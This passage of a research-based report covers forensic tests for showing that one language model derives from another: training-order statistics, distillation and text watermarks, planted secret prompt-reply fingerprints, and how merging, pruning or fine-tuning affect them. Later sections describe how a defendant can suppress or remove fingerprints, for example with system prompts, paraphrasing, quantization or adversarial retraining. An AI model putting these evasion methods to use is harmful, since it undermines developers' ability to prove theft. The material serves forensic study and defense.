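If the accuser shuffled the data properly and the suspect model is independent of the accuser's training run, a standard formula gives an exact p-value. The correlation is usually small (0.001 to 0.1), so the test needs many passages. With 10,000 passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.01, so a result of that size is unremarkable. With a million passages, the same result is ten times what chance typically produces.

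The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting their original training text. The test also distinguished the two Pythia models that looked related by match rate. The one trained on the full Pile had a p-value of about 10⁻²³ for its own training order and 0.15 for the other model's.

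The test contradicted the published description of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, which said that the model had trained on the Pile without duplicates. The model's probabilities showed no relation to the training order of the deduplicated data but matched the order of the full Pile, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The researchers concluded that somebody had probably mislabeled the model.

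The training order can also help show which model derived from the other and whether they only share a public ancestor, two questions that a weight comparison leaves open. If the accuser's model had derived from the defendant's, the defendant's model would show no trace of an order that the accuser chose later. If both had started from the same public model, the accuser could test only the order of its own later training, which the defendant's model wouldn't reflect unless it had drawn on the accuser's version. However, a low p-value rules out only independence. It doesn't by itself distinguish copied weights from distillation, and the study's main experiments used fine-tuned or averaged versions of the original models.

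### How much querying or text it takes

The researchers used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each for Pythia models and at least a million for OLMo models. They estimate that testing a commercial service would take about 64 million tokens and would have cost $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. That is affordable, but the estimate assumes about 56 million separate one-token requests, which a provider would probably notice or block.

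The estimate also assumes that the service reports token probabilities. If it returns only text, the accuser can send the beginning of a passage and check whether the reply continues it correctly. In an experiment on OLMo 7B itself, three million passages with one reply each gave a p-value of 0.00016.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from published text, without querying it. One approach looks for short phrases that the text shares with the training data and checks whether they come mostly from late in training. Even when an unmodified Pythia model had written the text, the median p-value was 0.025 with 1.3 million tokens and 0.002 with 6.4 million. The approach therefore needs too much text to help in most disputes over a few social media posts.

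The other approach needs far less text but much more computing. The accuser repeats the last part of its model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model finds the suspect model's text more predictable than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from an OLMo 2 model of 7 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. In experiments with tiny models, the method could no longer reliably detect derivation after the other developer had fine-tuned on an amount of data equal to 1% of the original training.

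### Proving the training order

In court, the accuser would have to prove that its record of the training order is genuine. A dishonest accuser could query the suspect model first, sort the passages from least to most probable, and present the result as its training order, which would produce a perfect correlation. To prevent this, a company can deposit a hash of its training order when training ends, as it would for a planted mark.

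The defendant should also ask whether the training data was in random order. Some developers save their best data for the end of training, and any good model might find that data easier to predict. Kuditipudi and colleagues deal with this by testing each stage of training separately, which works if the developer shuffled the data within each stage.

Many companies will hesitate to use the test because it exposes their training data, possibly including copyrighted books. The researchers suggest disclosing only a harmless part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test remains valid on a subset, but a smaller sample gives it less statistical power.

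### Earlier turns in a conversation

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows that a model's habits depend on the conversation so far, whereas tests that recognize a model by its replies assume those habits are stable. Tian considers a reseller that answers the first four turns with the expensive model a customer has paid for, then secretly switches to a cheaper one. A classifier that recognizes models by their writing caught DeepSeek standing in for Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had answered every turn, but only 72% after such a switch. For Claude Haiku, which comes from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

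The cheaper model was imitating the style of the earlier turns. When Tian rewrote those turns in the style of a third model, the replies became more like that model's instead. So an accuser who pastes the source model's answers into a prompt, perhaps as examples to follow, will make the suspect model look more like the source model, whether or not one derives from the other. It would be safer not to use prompts written by the source model.

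Conversation history can also make a genuine model fail an identity test. Tian asked nine models for random numbers and coin flips, because each model has recognizable preferences. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma 27B chose 3 in 94% of new conversations, but in long conversations it chose 7 77% of the time. An examiner relying on results from new conversations would have wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them. A standard statistical comparison of replies wrongly rejected each of the nine models in 55 to 100% of trials.

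*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a milder effect in 700 conversations between a small Qwen model and GPT-4.1 nano. It measured the chance that a classifier ranks a passage from one model above a passage from the other, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance fell from 0.88 for the opening turns to 0.775 for passages that went past the sixth turn. A majority vote over the later passages raised it to 0.818.

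Tian's remedy, LINEUP, compares replies that share the same conversation history. The examiner sends the whole conversation to the official version of the claimed model four times, then ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones by how typical it is of that model. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so a single last place is weak evidence. The examiner therefore repeats the comparison over four turns and combines the results. LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and caught 81% of the sessions with a substitute model. The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 when the claimed model was Sonnet.

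The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier run that collected them two to four days late, the test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions.

LINEUP checks whether a service is running a particular model, so it can't prove derivation. A descendant might fail it because fine-tuning had changed its replies. But a derivation test should also give the source model, the suspect model and the controls the same text, preferably in a new conversation for each prompt. A commercial product's hidden system prompt is part of that text, and the examiner can't copy it without the defendant's cooperation or a court order.

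### Distillation

Distillation can also produce a high match rate because a student imitates its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compared teachers with students built from Qwen and Llama models. After distillation, the students' answers were closer in meaning to the teachers', and classifiers were less accurate at telling them apart, although some differences remained.

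A match-rate test can't distinguish distillation from copying weights. Qiu and colleagues don't try to, because they count distillation as one way a model can descend from another. An expert who cited their accuracy figures to prove that a defendant had copied weights would be claiming more than they measured.

Similar replies are weak evidence of distillation as well, because shared training data, such as a public collection of a third model's answers, can produce the same resemblance.

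The name a model gives for itself is even weaker evidence. In Tian's experiments, a DeepSeek model gave its name as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. This doesn't prove that it derives from ChatGPT, because a model can pick up the name from ordinary web pages, where ChatGPT's answers are widespread. An operator can also choose the name. When Tian added a system prompt like those a reseller might use, every substitute gave the name of the model it had replaced.

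*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) tests whether a student model was distilled from a teacher by training one stand-in mixture-of-experts model on the teacher's answers and another on the student's, then comparing which experts each stand-in uses for the same input. The method identified the distilled models with 100% accuracy, but the teacher was always DeepSeek-R1 and the students were all versions of one small model, OLMoE. A court would want to know how often the method wrongly flags a model that learned from a different teacher or from the same public data.

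A text watermark gives the best evidence of distillation, because its secret key is random and shared training data can't explain a match with it. The method in *Watermark Basins* needs only the suspect model's replies. It calculates how the weights of a small, unrelated model would shift if that model were trained on those replies, then does the same for the teacher's text marked with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the shifts that unmarked text also causes, it ranks the keys by how closely their shifts match the shift from the suspect's replies. If the suspect model never learned from the marked text, the real key has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

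The researchers distilled 1,200 student models with 24 different architectures for each version of the watermark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of them when the mark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the previous best method. When the mark depended on three preceding tokens, the method detected 45%, compared with 1.3%.

These students had learned mathematics from the teacher and were tested on similar problems. In another experiment with the one-token mark, detection fell from 96% on problems like those in the training data to 3% on simpler school problems and to zero on coding and ordinary chat. An accuser therefore has to guess which skill the defendant copied. Fine-tuning the students on unmarked reasoning text also reduced detection to roughly chance.

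A watermark can serve as evidence only if the accuser was already marking its text when the defendant collected it. According to *Watermark Basins*, Anthropic marks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onward, so those marks can't help prove the accusations it made in February 2026.

A match also doesn't show how the marked text reached the student. The defendant may have bought a dataset without knowing where the answers came from. Stray copies on the web are a less convincing explanation, because the method did no better than chance with the three-token mark when 10% or less of the student's training examples contained it.

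## Looking for a mark the developer planted

If a suspect model answers a developer's secret prompt with the planted reply, shared training data can't easily explain the match. Distillation is also unlikely to explain it, because someone collecting a model's answers has no reason to send the secret prompt. A match is therefore evidence of copied weights.

### Secret prompts and replies

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version of the method. The developer:

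- writes ten prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT";
- gives all ten the same reply, the Japanese word for "hedgehog";
- adds 50 ordinary questions and answers, so that the model keeps behaving normally;
- fine-tunes the model on these 60 examples, which took less than a minute for a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights;
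- later sends the secret prompts to the suspect model and checks for the reply.

The method worked on all 11 models in the main experiments, but the mark was not well hidden. The prompts that trigger it look like gibberish, so anyone running a service can block them. The strange reply that serves as the mark also sometimes appears without its trigger. In one marked model, it appeared three times in 10,000 outputs that began from an empty prompt, so a thief who generated enough text might notice it.

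*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a fingerprint made of ordinary replies that the developer does not choose. The developer writes ten questions and a list of 256 phrases, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt", then hashes each question together with the other nine and the full list. Each hash determines which phrase becomes the reply to that question, and anyone can repeat the calculation in court. The suspect model passes a question if its answer begins with the assigned phrase, and two passes out of ten count as a match.

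A thief can plant a second mark in a stolen copy and claim to be its owner. Russinovich and colleagues would settle this by testing the earliest public version of each side's model. Both models should contain the original developer's mark, but only the later one should contain the thief's. A dated commitment to the secret pairs would also help.

### Thousands of pairs

A pair loses most of its use as evidence once the defendant has seen it, so a developer that expects several disputes needs many pairs. Planting many pairs can damage the model, especially if the prompts are normal English and the replies are random words. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, choose replies that are unusual but still make sense. Their software ranks the unmarked model's possible next words by probability, skips the top words that together account for 80%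 of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. For the prompt "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", the planted continuation was "as enzymes in the body".

Researchers planted 24,576 pairs of prompts and replies in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss of quality on standard tests. An older method that paired English prompts with random replies significantly damaged the model's quality after 256 pairs.

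A large supply also lets a developer give each business partner a copy with a different set of marks. If a copy leaks, the marks can show whose it was, which a comparison of weights usually can't do. Partners could try to defeat this by pooling their copies and suppressing any reply on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each pair to a random selection of copies, so that any small group shares some pairs. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and groups of three cheating partners, this method almost always identified at least one of the three when each copy contained about 500 pairs.

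### The chance of a coincidence

If an unrelated model has a chance *q* of giving any one secret reply, and the matches are independent, the chance that it gives all *n* replies is *qⁿ*, or *n* copies of *q* multiplied together.

| Pairs, all matched | *q* = 1/3 | *q* = 1/256 | *q* = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.000015 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
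| 10 | 0.00002 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻³⁰ |

In Nasery and colleagues' scheme, a model that has no information about which of the three words the developer drew can match at most 1/3 of the pairs on average. This limit holds whatever data the model trained on, so the accuser doesn't need control models to establish it. The actual chance of a match is usually much lower. For most of the unmarked public models that Nasery and colleagues checked, the planted word had a probability below 10% on most prompts.

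Further training often removes some of the pairs, so the expert also needs to know how strong the evidence from a partial match is. Nasery and colleagues prove that if the developer tests *M* pairs and requires *m* matches, the false-positive rate is at most exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/3)²), provided *m* is above *M*/3. With 100 pairs and 60 required matches, the bound is about 7 in 10 million.

For the two-in-ten rule, Russinovich and colleagues assumed that an unmarked model has a 1/1,000 chance of giving the assigned reply to each question, and calculated a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. They based the assumption on four models in which the assigned replies had average probabilities below 1/2,000 before marking. The chance may be different for other models. If it were 1/100, the false-positive rate would be about 0.4%, roughly 95 times higher.

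All these calculations fail if the matches aren't independent. In *Instructional Fingerprinting*, the ten prompts look alike and share one reply, "hedgehog". If one unrelated model in 1,000 answered any strange mixture of Chinese and Japanese with that word, the chance of an unrelated model matching every prompt could never fall below 1 in 1,000, even with a hundred more prompts of the same kind. This is far-fetched for "hedgehog", but it would be quite plausible for a reply such as "I don't understand".

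A dishonest accuser could exploit the same weakness in the two-in-ten rule. It could write ten requests that most chatbots answer with "Sure", then make small changes to the wording to get new hashes. About one version in 1,500 would assign "Sure" to at least two of the requests, and a computer could find one almost instantly. The test would then wrongly identify many unrelated models as derived from the accuser's. Russinovich and colleagues' proof that forgery is infeasible applies to matching every question, but their rule requires only two matches. Testing control models would expose the trick because they would answer "Sure" too.

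### When the defendant controls the replies

A company that runs the suspect model can change the model's answers before anyone sees them, and changing a single word defeats a test that requires an exact reply. A system prompt can have the same effect, even if the company wrote it for another reason. Russinovich and colleagues found that telling a marked model to talk like a pirate, or to discuss only the weather, could suppress the mark completely. They largely solved this by training the model with many different system prompts. But when they used GPT-4o to reword the replies, only two of the ten marks survived, just enough to pass.

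Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, also consider defendants who help one another. One defendant learns a secret pair during a lawsuit and passes it to another, who trains a stolen copy to forget it. Their scheme relies on a trusted registration authority and a neutral examiner, whom they call the judge:

- Before release, the authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to generate an encoder, a small program that turns text into a scrambled string. The authority also chooses the texts, such as short news items.
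- The developer trains its model to recover each text from the scrambled version. The model's answer includes extra symbols from an error-correcting code, which make it possible to repair a damaged answer.
- In a dispute, the judge sends a scrambled text to the suspect model, repairs the answer and measures how much of its wording agrees with the original text. An answer above a set threshold counts as a match, even if it isn't exact.
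- The judge uses a different text in the next dispute.

Since the encoder is kept outside the model, a thief who has all the weights still doesn't have the secret.

Xiong and colleagues tested iSeal on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights and reported a 100% success rate against more than ten kinds of attack, including deleting words, replacing them with synonyms, paraphrasing answers and training the model to forget a disclosed pair. Earlier methods, including *Instructional Fingerprinting*, fell to 0% under some of these attacks. The mark never responded to a wrong key, even one that differed from the real key in a single place.

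These results are better evidence about missed matches than about false ones, because the controls were the unmarked versions of the same models, with 100 texts for each comparison. An accused company would want to see results for models from other developers, especially ones trained to decode scrambled text. The mark also lowered Mistral 7B's average score on a set of language tasks from 64% to 55%, although Llama 2 13B lost only one point.

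The mathematical guarantee covers a limited number of wrong symbols, counted position by position. Deleting one symbol shifts all the later ones, so a single deletion could exceed the limit. A defendant could also refuse to answer any query that looks scrambled, and error correction can't recover a missing answer. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always returns the same output would evade any test of this kind. If an accuser suspects such filtering, it should ask the court to let an expert run the weights directly, without the defendant's software.

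### The green-list text watermark

One widely studied text watermark favors tokens on a "green list". Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, then raises the probability of the green ones. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words.

Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If the text has *N* tokens, a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary is green and the count is *G*, the z-score is

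*z* = (*G* − *γN*) / √(*Nγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The top of the fraction is the number of extra green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text should contain about 50 green tokens, with typical variation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the text contains 80, the z-score is 30/6.1, or about 4.9.

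The usual bell-curve approximation gives a p-value of about 1 in 2 million, but it is less accurate for rare results. An exact calculation gives about 1 in 450,000. An expert should report the exact figure, since the other side can easily check it.

Short texts are much harder to test. With the same settings and a threshold of 4, a 200-token text must contain at least 75 green tokens (37.5%), and a 50-token text at least 25 (50%).

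### When a text mark passes into another model

Researchers call marked text "radioactive" if a student trained on it picks up the preference for green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) studies how much marked text this takes. The researchers had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the original Llama 7B on mixtures containing 0 to 100% marked text.

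The ordinary detector works poorly on the student's output, because the student learns the preference only in the context of particular token sequences that it saw in training. The researchers therefore gave the student marked text from the teacher and looked at which token it would choose next at each point. This applies the detector to the model's predictions instead of to a finished text, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains. When the researchers could see only the student's replies, they sent it the teacher's instructions and scored the parts of its answers most likely to show the mark.

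The share of marked text they needed depended on their access to the student and on whether they had the texts it was trained on:

| Access to the student | Has the training texts? | Marked share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Replies only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Token probabilities | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Replies only | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

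The last row is closest to most disputes, in which the student is a commercial service and the accuser can't tell which accounts collected the text. That test used about 10,000 queries. The percentages refer to the fine-tuning data, which is a tiny part of all the data a model is trained on, so they don't mean that marking 10% of a company's output would be enough.

They aren't universal thresholds either. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) lists the mark's strength, the model's size and the fine-tuning method among the other factors. The number of preceding tokens that determine the green list matters a great deal. When all the training text was marked and the researchers could see only replies, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. This helps explain the weaker results with a three-token mark in *Watermark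 Basins*. Testing in the wrong language also weakens the result, because the student has seen few of the relevant sequences.

The most serious error in the 2024 study came from repeated text. If a prompt contains marked phrases, a model that was not trained on marked text may still copy them into its answer, and the detector will count the copied green tokens as evidence. Before the researchers corrected for this, a student model not trained on marked text gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in tests where the researchers could see only its replies. After they excluded repeated sequences and any that were already in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model. A defendant should ask for the list of tokens the expert scored and check that it contains no copies.

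A company that distills marked text may not notice anything unusual. In the later experiment with DeepSeek's answers, Sander and colleagues found that students improved about as much on school mathematics with marked answers as with unmarked ones. A student may also pick up a mark without seeing the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's own answers, and a pattern in those scores left a detectable mark on how the student solved problems and presented its answers.

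Such tests could soon matter for Claude. According to Anthropic's help page, the company is adding text watermarks to new models and to those released before August 2, 2026. For several older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks tokens. A defendant who changed those settings could have collected text with a weak mark or none.

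Anthropic also states that the mark contains no information about the person, organization or chat that produced the text, so it can't show who collected the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that the mark could also end up on a press release that a person wrote and then asked Claude to tidy up, translate or format. A company that trained on many such documents might have an innocent explanation for a weak signal.

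### A test of text watermarks against court standards

Tamim and Khan's *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three text watermarks against the Daubert factors and NIST's guide to digital evidence. The first, KGW, uses the preceding token to determine its green list. The second, Unigram, uses one fixed green list throughout. The third was an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text, which can also return "uncertain".

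For each method, they generated 30 texts of 50 tokens, two from each of 15 prompts. They had a small Qwen model paraphrase the texts repeatedly, and kept a paraphrase only if software rated its meaning as close to the original and its wording had changed enough. This left 846 valid runs.

| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid paraphrase runs | 304 | 306 | 236 |
| Marked texts missed before paraphrasing | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
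| Detected marks lost after paraphrasing | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 (98.3%) |
| Paraphrased human texts flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

SynthID-Text's results were especially unstable. The detector returned an uncertain result for all 24 marked texts it missed, and moving its threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of its classifications. It also flagged a standard typing-test sentence as marked.

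Tamim and Khan conclude that each of the three methods satisfies only two of the five Daubert factors, testing and peer review. The methods fail on error rates, which vary too much with the set-up, and on standards, because no accepted forensic procedure exists. General acceptance is partial, since researchers accept the methods but forensic examiners don't use them. Tamim and Khan also score each method out of 60, and Unigram reached the 40 points required for conditional approval despite missing 83% of the texts carrying its watermark. They treat this as a warning about scorecards.

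The removal rates are based on fewer texts than they seem to be. The 100 lost KGW marks came from repeated paraphrases of nine texts, because the detector had missed the other 21. The Unigram figure comes from five texts and the SynthID-Text figure from six. Even if nine independent texts all lose their marks, the true removal rate could be as low as about 72%.

The miss rates are probably due largely to the short texts and the particular settings. An earlier study that Tamim and Khan cite detected SynthID-Text in 99.8% of unaltered texts, compared with 20% in their own test. But the earlier study also found that paraphrasing a text once with ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for every method it tested, so the weakness against paraphrasing seems real.

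Tamim and Khan imagine a defense lawyer who paraphrases a marked document in court and shows that the mark has disappeared. This would prove that marks are easy to remove, but the original document would still contain one. A high miss rate makes the absence of a mark weak evidence that a human wrote the text, but it does little to discredit a mark that the detector finds. False positives are a better reason to doubt a detected mark. KGW and Unigram had none in 237 texts each, although the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. SynthID-Text had a false positive rate of 5.4%, which gives an opponent a much stronger objection.

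The study has little direct bearing on whether one model derives from another, because it didn't test planted prompts and replies or train any student models. An examiner can send a suspect model hundreds of secret prompts or score hundreds of thousands of its tokens, whereas a document contains a fixed amount of text. Paraphrasing a document also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The nearest equivalent to paraphrasing in a derivation case is a defendant who rewords every reply. The results for Chain & Hash and iSeal are better evidence about that than this study, which used 15 prompts per text watermark.

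The criticism about standards does apply to planted marks. Russinovich and colleagues accept two matches out of ten, while *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which plants a pattern in the structure of a model's answers, requires 22 out of 100. Without an agreed procedure, an accuser has to justify its own threshold.

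## What further training, merging and deliberate alteration do to the tests

A suspect model is rarely an exact copy, so an expert needs to know how well a test works on models altered for ordinary business reasons or to hide their origin.

### A benchmark of altered models

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares eight tests on the same models, using a benchmark called LeaFBench. The benchmark contains 149 versions of seven public models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. Developers changed the weights of some versions by fine-tuning, quantizing or merging. Others have unchanged weights but run with a different system prompt, different settings or extra documents to consult. The researchers compared each of 13 source models with all 149 versions, which gave 1,937 pairs.

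The table gives each test's AUC, which is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen derived model above a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the share of derived models that each test detects when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models.

| Test | What it compares | Access | AUC | Derived models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
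| PDF | How widely the weights vary from layer to layer | Weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Products of weights | Weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Internal signals | Weights | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | How training would adjust the weights | Weights | 0.798 | 37% |
| TRAP | Replies to prompts built for the source model | Queries | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | The overall distribution of replies | Queries | 0.654 | 36% |
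| LLMmap | Replies to hand-written questions | Queries | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | The average meaning of replies | Queries | 0.581 | 28% |

Even the best query test in the last column missed 64% of the derived models. On fine-tuned models, the query tests had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.62, so some did little better than guessing. Changing the system prompt or settings weakened the tests less than changing the weights did.

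The query tests also did worse when the source was a raw pretrained model than when it was a chat version, probably because raw models give more varied replies. For Qwen2.5-7B, TRAP's AUC was 0.55 with the raw model and 0.84 with the chat version.

PDF and HuRef distinguished derived models from unrelated ones perfectly for 12 of the 13 source models. The exception was TinyLlama, where PDF's AUC fell to 0.88, so a high average can hide a model family on which the test is much weaker. PDF's result also depends on the seven families in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested a method of this type on a wider range of models and found that scores for derived and unrelated models overlapped.

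### Long training, reinforcement learning and pruning

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, tested seven methods on descendants of Llama 2 7B, including CodeLlama and Llemma, which had each trained on at least 500 billion additional tokens. The direct cosine similarity between the weights was above 0.99 after light fine-tuning, but only 0.53 for CodeLlama and 0.51 for Llemma. An expert with a fixed cutoff of 0.9 would have missed both. But HuRef's developers found a similarity of only about 0.01 for unrelated models, so 0.5 is still a clear match if the expert compares it with results from control models. The permutation test also detected Llemma easily.

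The researchers' own method, AttnDiff, gives two models the same 60 pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "never" and "always", and compares how each model's attention shifts between the sentences in a pair. CodeLlama and Llemma both scored at least 0.98 against Llama 2 on AttnDiff and at least 0.99 on REEF.

ProFLingo, a query test, constructs prompts that make the source model give wrong answers, then counts how often the suspect model gives the same ones. CodeLlama gave the same wrong answer on 20% of the prompts and Llemma on 14%, compared with 52% for the lightly fine-tuned Vicuna.

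Pruning can defeat a direct comparison of weights. When developers removed whole parts of Llama 2 to make models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, the cosine similarity was zero, presumably because the positions no longer corresponded. REEF still scored these models above 0.92 and AttnDiff above 0.98. Setting individual weights to zero left the direct similarity at about 0.96. In October 2026, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reported a similar pattern, with direct comparisons weakening on some heavily fine-tuned models while its own method's scores stayed close to 1.

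Reinforcement learning is the least tested of these changes. Zhang and colleagues report that AttnDiff remains stable after training on human preferences. Such training is often brief, so the result may not hold for the large-scale reinforcement learning that Cursor applied to Kimi K2.5.

### Planted marks after fine-tuning

Studies disagree about whether planted marks survive fine-tuning. *DNF* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased Chain & Hash marks but left every instructional fingerprint working. *KinGuard* (2026) also found that Chain & Hash marks disappeared, but found instructional fingerprinting unreliable. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), two earlier kinds of mark, including instructional fingerprinting, survived training on French conversations at rates of 0 to 40%.

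Each of these studies proposes a new mark and tests the older ones for comparison. Differences in the models, training data and number of steps probably explain much of the disagreement. The mark in *ForgetMark* (2026), for example, faded gradually as fine-tuning continued. An accuser should measure survival itself instead of relying on a published rate, by planting its mark in a copy of its model, fine-tuning the copy in several ways and recording how many secret prompts still work.

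Quantization can hide a mark as well. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) tested a watermark designed to appear only when the model runs at full precision. It appeared in 98% of replies at full precision and in none after quantization to 8 bits. This makes the mark useless against a defendant who serves only the quantized version.

### Why merging weakens a mark

A model gives a planted reply if that reply scores higher than the ordinary one. Suppose the planted reply leads by 6 points in the marked model and trails by 4 in an unmarked one. If merging averaged these scores, the planted reply would still lead by 1 point in an equal merge, and the mark would still work. If the marked model made up only 30% of the merge, the lead would be 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, and the mark would disappear. Merging real models doesn't average their scores this exactly, but the example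 explains why a mark can vanish suddenly as the marked model's share falls.

Cong and colleagues merged a Llama 2 chat model containing an instructional fingerprint with WizardMath, an unmarked mathematics model from the same family. They then tried eight secret prompts. The table compares plain averaging with TIES, a method that keeps the largest changes from each model and averages only those that point in the same direction.

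| Share of marked model | Lead in the example | Prompts working, plain averaging | Prompts working, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 30% | −1 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 40% | 0 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 50% | 1 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 60% | 2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

They conclude that the fingerprint survives every good merge, defined as one that keeps at least 70% of each parent's ability. A defendant who mainly wanted the mathematical ability wouldn't need to meet that standard. When the models were merged by plain averaging with a 20% share of the marked model, the fingerprint was gone, but the merged model still solved 48% of the mathematics problems, close to WizardMath's 52%. *KinGuard* used nearly the same pair of models and reports that merging quickly erased instructional fingerprints.

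*MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) trains a mark on a simulated merged model so that it will survive merging. The method addresses ordinary merging, not a defendant who actively looks for the mark.

### Why a weight comparison can find both parents

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same public model. In one pair of weights, the first developer's changes are 0.2 and 0, and the second's are 0 and 0.2. Averaging the two models leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.1. These have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each developer's changes, while the two developers' changes have a similarity of zero to each other. An expert who subtracts the public model's weights can therefore detect both parents. With three equal parents whose changes are unrelated, the similarity to each would be about 0.58.

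Without that subtraction, a high score may be very weak evidence that one model derives from another. EvoLLM-JP-7B is a merge of three models, and its direct cosine similarity to each is about 0.999. *FNF* (2026) also matched it to all three by comparing internal signals. But all three parents descend from Mistral 7B, so a Mistral descendant that had no part in the merge would probably score nearly as high.

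Bin Adil and Aamir try to distinguish a merged model's real parents from other related models by measuring how much of the difference left by the best single parent disappears when they add a second one. For one real merge, the second parent removed 78% of that difference. An irrelevant relative typically removes about 25% by chance, so their tool requires at least 30% before it reports a merge. Monarch-7B, a genuine merge of three models, reached only 22%, and the tool called it ambiguous.

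### Results for each kind of change

The next table compares the three kinds of test. The AUC figures under weight access are for HuRef and PDF. The percentages for planted marks are the share of attempts in which the mark still appeared. A dash indicates a missing result.

| Change | Weight access | Query access | Planted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | Shao and colleagues: AUC 0.98 | Shao and colleagues: AUC 0.51–0.62 | *DNF*: 0% for Chain & Hash, 100% for instructional fingerprinting |
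| Long continued training | Zhang and colleagues: direct similarity 0.51–0.53, REEF at least 0.99 | Zhang and colleagues: ProFLingo 14–20% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | Zhang and colleagues: AttnDiff stable after preference training | – | – |
| Quantization | Shao and colleagues: AUC 1.00 | Shao and colleagues: AUC 0.53–0.74 | Cong and colleagues: 0% for a mark that works only at full precision |
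| Pruning | Zhang and colleagues: direct similarity 0–0.96, REEF at least 0.92 | Zhang and colleagues: ProFLingo 2–18% | – |
| Merging | Shao and colleagues: AUC 0.985–1.00 | Shao and colleagues: AUC 0.57–0.67 | Cong and colleagues: 63–100% for instructional fingerprinting in equal merges |
| Distillation into a student built on the source model | Shao and colleagues: AUC 1.00 | Shao and colleagues: AUC 0.52–0.57 | – |
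| Distillation into a student with new weights | Thakur and Khoury: no match | – | – |

Shao and colleagues call a model derived only if it inherits weights, so their perfect scores in the distillation rows come from student models that already contained the source model's weights.

### Defendants who try to evade a test

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten query-based schemes, most of them planted marks, against a defendant who has the weights, runs the service and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts. This defendant could make every prompt fail for eight of the schemes, including MergePrint, 94% of prompts fail for another and 65% for the last. The model's loss of usefulness, measured on four standard benchmarks, was mostly below 10%.

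Some of the complete failures depended on how strictly the researchers checked the reply. When they accepted the expected Chain & Hash reply anywhere in the model's answer, 95% of the prompts failed rather than 100%. If each prompt had a 5% chance of working, the two-in-ten rule would still detect the model only about 9% of the time.

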